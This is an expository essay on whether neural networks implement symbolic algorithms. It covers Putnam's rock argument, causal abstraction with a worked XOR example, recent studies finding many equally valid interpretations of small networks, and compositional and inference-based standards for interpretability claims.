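A symbolist gains evidence that networks can learn constituents from examples and that these constituents affect what the network does. This helps answer the complaint that networks have only labels. The symbolist would next look for rules that connect the stored question to the answer. *Emergent Symbol-like Number Variables in Artificial Neural Networks* does this for simple number tasks by comparing what networks do with algorithms that apply rules to variables. Language models also contain components that copy text largely regardless of its content, as a symbolic rule would. But Griffiths and colleagues note that one well-known mechanism, which completes sentences such as "John gave a drink to…", breaks down after small changes in syntax. If most mechanisms are this fragile, a symbolist would have evidence that networks store symbols but not that they reason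 with them symbolically.

A connectionist can point out that nobody built this structure in. Training also helps to explain which structure appears. In the networks that sorted letters alphabetically, where the original order does not matter, even the bag-of-words formula worked reasonably well. This explanation uses general principles, as Goldsmith wanted. But a connectionist who thinks symbols are only a loose summary of a network's behaviour must explain why editing them changes the answers so reliably. This view would be even harder to defend if the formula also fitted ordinary prose and a model wrote just as well from the formula's vectors as from its own.

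The results support Smolensky's position most, because networks that nobody designed to follow the formula he published in 1990 come close to it. But his position also has the most to lose from better measurements. McCoy and colleagues do not say which limit they mean, though their candidates include more training, larger networks and greater numerical precision. If none of these brought networks closer to the formula, "limit" would be the wrong word. If the networks' departures from the formula proved to be noise that does not affect later layers, the networks would be implementing a symbol system, which Smolensky said in 1988 would be a defeat. To vindicate him, researchers would have to find departures that help the networks do something no set of symbolic rules could do.

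## Telling a true interpretation from one imposed on the network

A symbolist might find rules that lead from a network's stored question to its answer. There is an old worry that such rules prove nothing, because someone free to choose what each state means may be able to find any rule in any system. Searle's example was a wall that supposedly adds 0 and 1. The philosopher Hilary Putnam gave a more careful version of the argument in 1988, which Chalmers (1996) sets out step by step in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*

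A finite-state automaton is an abstract machine with a fixed list of states and a rule for which state follows which. Take one that alternates between states A and B, and compare it with a rock between 12:00 and 12:07. The rock is never in exactly the same physical condition twice, since changing radiation and gravity always affect it slightly. Call its conditions during the seven minutes s₁ to s₇, and define

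a = s₁ or s₃ or s₅ or s₇

b = s₂ or s₄ or s₆

If a stands for A and b for B, the rock goes through A, B, A, B, A, B, A, just as the automaton does. The same method works for any automaton without inputs, so Putnam concluded that every ordinary physical system implements every such automaton.

Chalmers replied, much as Block did to Searle, that the rock only happened to go through the right sequence. To implement the automaton, the rock would have to go from a to b whenever it was in a, even if the weather had been different. The mapping must also cover states that did not occur. If the automaton has a rule that C leads to D, some state of the rock must correspond to C and reliably lead to one that corresponds to D.

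Chalmers showed that this reply is too weak. Suppose the rock contains a clock, which reliably runs through a series of states, and a dial, which stays wherever someone sets it. Each dial setting gives a new series of states, which we can map to the automaton's remaining states. Adding inputs does not fully solve the problem either. Imagine one device that always outputs 0, and another that works out whether its input is prime and then outputs 0 regardless. If the simple device also has a dial and keeps a record of its inputs, it implements the prime tester under some mapping.

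Chalmers's stronger reply was that a computation's states have parts. Each part must correspond to a separate region of the physical system, and the rules must hold for every combination of values that the parts could take. A fake implementation could meet this condition only if every part recorded the whole previous state. With three parts, it would triple in size at each step and be about 5 × 10⁴⁷ times larger after 100 steps. Chalmers admitted that such giant fakes remain logically possible and that he had no precise rule to exclude them. (Bishop, in *Counterfactuals cannot count*, rejected the appeal to what would have happened.)

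### Three formulas for one network

Neural networks are much better suited to this test than rocks, because we can set any unit to any value and see what happens. Here is a network that comes on when exactly one of A and B is on:

OR unit: on if A + B − 0.5 > 0

AND unit: on if A + B − 1.5 > 0

Output: on if OR − AND − 0.5 > 0

Two formulas describe its answers equally well:

1. (A or B) and not (A and B)
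2. (A and not B) or (B and not A)

For the input (1,0), the OR unit is on, the AND unit is off, and the output unit's total is 0.5, so it comes on. Now suppose we force the AND unit on. The total falls to 1 − 1 − 0.5 = −0.5 and the output goes off. Formula 1 predicts this, because we have made "A and B" true. Formula 2 does not. It joins its two parts with "or", so making another part true could never turn the output off. (A different network, with hidden units for "A and not B" and "B and not A", would follow formula 2.)

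One such test may not be enough. Consider a third formula:

3. Exactly one of "A or B" and "A and B" is true

This also gives the right answer for all four inputs, and it passes the test we just did. It fails if we force the AND unit on for the input (0,0):

| Input and change | Formula 1 | Formula 3 | Network |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1,0), AND unit forced on | off | off | off |
| (0,0), AND unit forced on | off | on | off |

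No ordinary input turns the AND unit on and leaves the OR unit off, so we could never have distinguished formulas 1 and 3 by watching the network run.

### Causal abstraction

Researchers call the general form of this test causal abstraction. A high-level algorithm explains a network if matching interventions on the two give matching results. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, express it as

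τ(Run(Lᵢ)) = Run(H_ω(i))

Here L is the network, H is the algorithm, and i is an intervention on the network. ω maps i to the matching intervention on the algorithm, and τ translates the network's states into the algorithm's. In our example, i forces the AND unit on, ω(i) makes "A and B" true, and τ maps 1 to true and 0 to false. Under the symbolist standard, each ordinary step of a system had to match a step of reasoning, while causal abstraction requires the match to hold after an intervention as well.

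Researchers often use activation patching, also called an interchange intervention. For instance, they might give our network the input (0,0) but replace the AND unit's activation with the one it has on (1,1). Interchange intervention accuracy is the percentage of such swaps after which the network gives the answer that the algorithm predicts.

A variable in the algorithm can correspond to several units. Suppose a network sees two pairs of objects and has to say whether both pairs match or both differ. The obvious algorithm compares the objects in each pair and then compares the two results. In a network that Geiger and colleagues describe, built by hand, two units carry out the first comparison on the numbers x₁ and x₂:

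h₁ = max(0, x₁ − x₂)

h₂ = max(0, x₂ − x₁)

If the numbers are 3 and 5, the units output 0 and 2. The two outputs are equal only when x₁ and x₂ are equal, so we can read "equal outputs" as "same".

Trained networks are rarely this tidy. In an earlier experiment, researchers studied a network trained on this task and found no groups of units that matched the algorithm's variables. They did find a match after rotating the space of activations, which describes the same activations using different axes. To intervene, they converted the activations to the new axes, replaced some of the coordinates, and converted back. McCoy and colleagues' edits to GPT-OSS also changed many units at once. But if we can choose the axes freely, Putnam's worry may apply again.

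### How many explanations fit one small network?

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, 2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three units each on the same task as ours. It was small enough for them to search exhaustively for explanations, which they did in two ways.

In the first search, they looked for circuits, which are subsets of the network's units and connections, and kept the 85 that got every answer right when run on their own. Then they looked for ways to read each unit in a circuit as a logic gate consistent with the units feeding it. They found an average of 535.8 readings per circuit, or 45,543 in total.

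The second search started with two algorithms and used interchange interventions to test where in the network each might be carried out. Both algorithms passed perfectly, in a total of 159 places.

One unit can have several readings. Suppose a unit outputs A + B, which is 0, 1 or 2. If we count any output above 0.5 as "true", the unit computes "or"; if we count only outputs above 1.5, it computes "and". Six hidden units with three readings each would have 3⁶ = 729 combinations of readings.

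The disagreement is somewhat smaller than it looks from these numbers. The two readings of A + B are both parts of a better one, in which the unit counts how many inputs are on. Méloux and colleagues excluded that reading by allowing only readings with two values. Some of the 85 circuits may differ only in connections that hardly matter. An algorithm's variable may also really be in two places, if one layer computes it and the next passes it on. But the finding that two different algorithms passed the intervention test perfectly is harder to dismiss.

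The problem got worse in larger networks. As the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 in the search that began with circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 in the search that began with algorithms. No network had exactly one match in the circuit search, and fewer than 2% did in the algorithm search. Méloux and colleagues also trained a network to tell handwritten zeros from ones and found 3,209 working circuits in its last few layers alone.

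### An algorithm in an untrained model

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved a result closer to Putnam's. If we put no limit on how complicated the map may be, then any algorithm for a task matches any network that meets five conditions:

- The possible inputs can be counted, as sentences can.
- Every layer keeps different inputs distinct.
- In every layer, some pattern of activations leads to each possible output.
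- The network has enough units and layers to fit the algorithm's variables in the right order.
- The network solves the task.

Roughly, if each input produces different activations, a complicated enough map can identify the input from them. It can also convert every swap into activations that make the network produce the algorithm's answer. The theorem covers only swaps of values that come from actual inputs, but researchers normally test these.

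Sutter and colleagues then tried to find such maps in Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters, using sentences such as "Juana and Kristi found a mango, and Kristi gave it to", which should continue with "Juana". Their algorithm had one internal variable, which recorded whether the names came in the order ABAB or ABBA. They trained the map, a separate network that can be run backwards, to make the model's answers after swaps match the algorithm's.

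With a complicated map, interchange intervention accuracy reached 100% even in models with random weights. These models had learned nothing, so the solution must have come from the map. The map could also align the algorithm with the two smallest trained models, which never learned the task.

Simpler maps gave more informative results. The largest model began to learn the task after about 3,000 training steps. An eight-layer map gave nearly perfect accuracy throughout training, but the accuracy of a linear map, which can only rotate or reflect the activations, rose roughly in step with the model's own performance. Sutter and colleagues felt this favoured the linear map, but admitted they could not formally justify their preference. Linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model, which suggests that even they may have learned part of the task.

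### Restricting the map, or accepting several explanations

One reply is to allow only linear maps, which is reasonable if the rest of the network can easily use information stored linearly. But some networks store information in other ways. Geiger and colleagues cite small networks trained to repeat sequences, in which the direction of a vector identifies a symbol and its size gives the symbol's position. A linear map could miss a real algorithm in such a network.

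A second reply is to test the map on new cases. Sutter and colleagues trained a map on sentences with one set of names, and its accuracy was low when they tested it on different names. The map had apparently memorised facts about particular names, although other trained maps worked on new examples similar to their training data.

Geiger and colleagues combine these replies. They accept that a network may implement many algorithms in a minimal sense, because an intervention that works gives us control over the network. But they argue that a good explanation must also predict what the system will do in new situations. Suppose a child can tell whether two shapes and two faces show the same relation. If the child is really comparing the results of two comparisons, the skill should carry over to arrows pointing up and down. An elaborate map that fits only the shapes and faces can't predict how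 the child will do with arrows. This is a good answer to Putnam, though it makes the quality of an explanation depend on which new situations we care about.

Méloux and colleagues consider accepting several explanations. Physicists can describe the same motion with either Lagrangian or Hamiltonian mechanics, which assume different underlying entities but make the same predictions. If we only want to predict or control a network, we may not need a single explanation. This works when the explanations agree about every case that matters. Formulas 1 and 3 agreed on all normal inputs but disagreed after an intervention, so an engineer who plans to modify a network has to know which is right.

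They also consider stricter criteria, such as requiring an explanation to account for all of the network's states and to give a causal justification for whatever it leaves out. Simplicity alone did not single out one explanation in their experiments, and they doubt that an explanation should be rejected just because it uses one more unit than a completely different one.

Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, test whether two models work in the same way without specifying what that way is. They make a variant of one model by changing parts that don't affect its behaviour on the task, so the variant should have the same interpretation. If the second model shares that interpretation, its activations should be as likely to resemble the variant's as the first model's are. The score is 1 when this holds and 0 when each model always resembles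 its own variants more.

To check the method, they built six algorithms for deciding whether ten numbers are a rearrangement of 1 to 10, and 100 networks for each algorithm. Pairs of networks with the same algorithm scored high. Pairs with different algorithms averaged 0.43 when both sorted the numbers and 0.01 when one sorted and the other counted. On sentences like the one about Juana, models averaged 0.73 within the GPT-2 family, 0.92 within the Pythia family, and only 0.13 between the two. The low score between families agrees with earlier findings that they use different circuits.

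The method could let researchers interpret a small model and apply the result to a larger one. But it relies on linear comparisons of activations and requires knowing in advance which parts are irrelevant to the task. It also doesn't assign a meaning to any part, so a symbolist would still need an interpretation of at least one model in each family.

### Compositional interpretability

The closest modern version of the symbolist standard is in Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026), in *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*. They distinguish a network's parts and wiring from what each part computes. If f is a part, f is the function that it computes. We can then arrive at a meaning in two ways, by labelling the part directly (I_S) or by working out what it computes and interpreting that (I_C). They require the two to agree:

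I_S = I_C ∘ ·

The symbol ∘ means that we apply the operation on its right first. For a single part, the requirement is I_S(f) = I_C(f). For example, the AND unit in our network computes a function that returns 1 only if A + B is above 1.5, which we interpret as "both are on". The unit's label must therefore also be "both are on". The label "at least one is on" would fail the requirement, however well it fitted our theory of the network.

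The meanings must also combine as the parts do. The hidden units mean "at least one is on" and "both are on", and the output unit means "the first but not the second". Together, these mean "exactly one is on", which is what the whole network computes. A complete interpretation explains every part in this way. Harnad required the same of symbol systems, but Gauderis and colleagues also allow partial interpretations and aim to make them as complete as possible. Decision trees already have complete interpretations, since we can read the question at every branch.

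We could satisfy these conditions cheaply by labelling every part "a mathematical function". Gauderis and colleagues therefore add that someone who has only the labels must be able to reconstruct roughly what each part computes:

d(f, I_C*(I_S(f))) ≤ ε

Here I_C* turns a label back into a function, d measures how far that function is from the real one, and ε is the largest error we accept. The label "both are on" is enough to rebuild the AND unit, but "a mathematical function" is not. If every error is zero, the rebuilt parts together behave exactly like the network. If we allow small errors, later parts may magnify them, so we would also have to check the rebuilt network as a whole.

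### Shorter descriptions

Many explanations may pass these tests, and Gauderis and colleagues prefer the one with the shortest description. They measure the length in bits and divide it into two amounts:

total length = length of the parts and wiring + length of the interpretation

Their worked example is a simple classifier that identifies an animal and its colour from 64 input numbers. They count 8 bits for each weight and 16 for each part or wire.

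| Description of the classifier | Parts and wires | Weights | Total bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| One large table | 3 | 256 | 2,096 |
| Separate parts for animal and colour, sharing some inputs | 10 | 208 | 1,824 |
| The same, without a useless connection to the colour part | 9 | 200 | 1,744 |

The last step removes one wire (16 bits) and eight weights (64 bits) without changing what the classifier does. It also makes the classifier easier to understand, because the animal and colour parts no longer overlap.

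Counting the interpretation's length could help with Putnam's worry. A map from an untrained language model to an algorithm has to contain most of the solution itself, so its description should be very long. But the table leaves this length out, and nobody has a reliable way to measure it, because it depends on what the reader already knows.

Gauderis and colleagues proved that making the parts and wiring shorter improves the total if it does not make the interpretation longer by more than it saves. They did not prove that this condition usually holds, and a shorter network might have stranger parts that need a longer interpretation. They are optimistic because they conjecture that people can understand most of the important behaviour of an intelligent system. They say that their theorems do not need the conjecture, but without it we have less reason to expect that we will understand short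 descriptions.

Gauderis and colleagues also rely on a theorem that any function a computer can calculate efficiently has a description made of a manageable number of small parts. The theorem does not show how to find those parts in a trained network, or that we would have names for them. They worked mainly on how to divide a network up, and left describing the parts, testing the descriptions and automating the search to future work. They define precisely what a systematic interpretation would be, but their worked example is a small linear classifier that they designed themselves.

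### What does a result establish?

Until someone has a complete interpretation of a large model, researchers must decide what to conclude from partial ones. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, proposed rules for this, drawing on similar mistakes in neuroscience. The rules all rest on a warning that results depend on how we measure. For example, the effect of swapping activations can change with how researchers alter the original prompt. The table applies the paper's five main principles.

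| Finding | What it supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| A unit or feature matches a concept | This may be a useful thing to study | Whether the explanation lies in single units, groups or larger patterns |
| We can read a fact from the activations | The information is there | Whether the network uses it |
| Changing a component changes the answer | The component matters | What job it does |
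| Several components have known jobs | Each contributes in a certain way | How they depend on one another |
| One network works in a certain way | An account of that network | Whether it holds for other tasks, sizes or training runs |

Disabling a component can mislead researchers about what it does. Suddenly silencing a certain region of a zebra finch's brain disrupts the bird's song, but the song recovers if the region is permanently destroyed. The sudden silencing also disturbed other circuits, so it did not show what the region itself contributed. In language models, removing a component can instead hide its contribution, because later components sometimes compensate. Hu and colleagues recommend identifying a component's job by deriving predictions from rival accounts of it, including what should change and what should not.

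An experiment on mice shows how to move from what each part of a network does to how the parts are organised. Before a mouse moves, neurons in both halves of its brain become active in preparation. When researchers briefly silenced one side, its activity soon returned to normal. When they silenced both, it did not recover by the end of the delay before the movement. Either side could therefore maintain the preparatory activity and restore it in the other, which no study of one side alone could have shown.

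Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, make a related argument by distinguishing three kinds of claim, using the example of a model that refuses harmful requests. If we can predict refusals from a layer's activations, we have found a correlation. If changing the activations makes refusals more common, we have found an effect on the prompts we tested, but not necessarily *the* mechanism of refusal or one that will withstand new attempts to trick the model. The third kind of claim is about one occasion, for example that a certain change would have made the model refuse a request that it granted.

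Joshi and colleagues think claims about single occasions mostly can't be verified without special data. This seems too pessimistic for simple changes to a network. We can run the same prompt again with the change, unlike a doctor who wonders whether another drug would have saved a patient. It is harder to know that we changed only the model's "intention to refuse".

They argue more generally that evidence usually narrows the possible explanations to a group without selecting one. The outputs of our small network were consistent with all three formulas, the first intervention ruled out formula 2, and the second ruled out formula 3. In one of their examples, iron filings look and weigh the same, but bringing a magnet near them shows that only one is magnetised. Similarly, two explanations of a network may seem equivalent only because nobody has tried the intervention that distinguishes them.

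Hu and colleagues do not specify how many interventions are enough, and they did not test their rules on a new network. But their distinction between carrying information and using it applies directly to earlier cases, such as Berkeley's unit 8 and Anthropic's two "green" features.

### A mistake or a different rule?

A symbolist can expect a system to have fewer possible interpretations as it does more with the same parts, as happened when we made the adding machine multiply. Méloux and colleagues found some support for this. When they trained networks of a fixed size to compute four logic gates instead of one, the number of explanations fell, possibly because the networks had fewer spare units. Making the networks larger increased the number. We therefore can't assume that a language model has only a few possible interpretations just because it does so many things.

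A connectionist can take Sutter and colleagues' results on untrained models as a warning that the algorithms we find in a network may come from the maps we use to find them. But simple maps worked much better on trained models than on untrained ones, so training must have changed something that those maps could detect. General principles of learning might explain why training made that change, but the connectionist would still have to say what the change was.

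Even a good map may not fit the network perfectly. Suppose a network compares pairs of shapes correctly but always treats one particular square and diamond as the same. Geiger and colleagues point out that we could say it follows the ordinary comparison algorithm and misrepresents this pair. We could also say it perfectly follows a different algorithm with an exception for this pair. The second account matches the network more exactly, but the first is simpler and lets us call the answer a mistake. A symbolist will usually prefer the first. A follower of Smolensky can accept it as an approximation and use the units to explain the exception. If further training corrected the error, that would be some evidence that the ordinary algorithm was the better guide to how the network learns.
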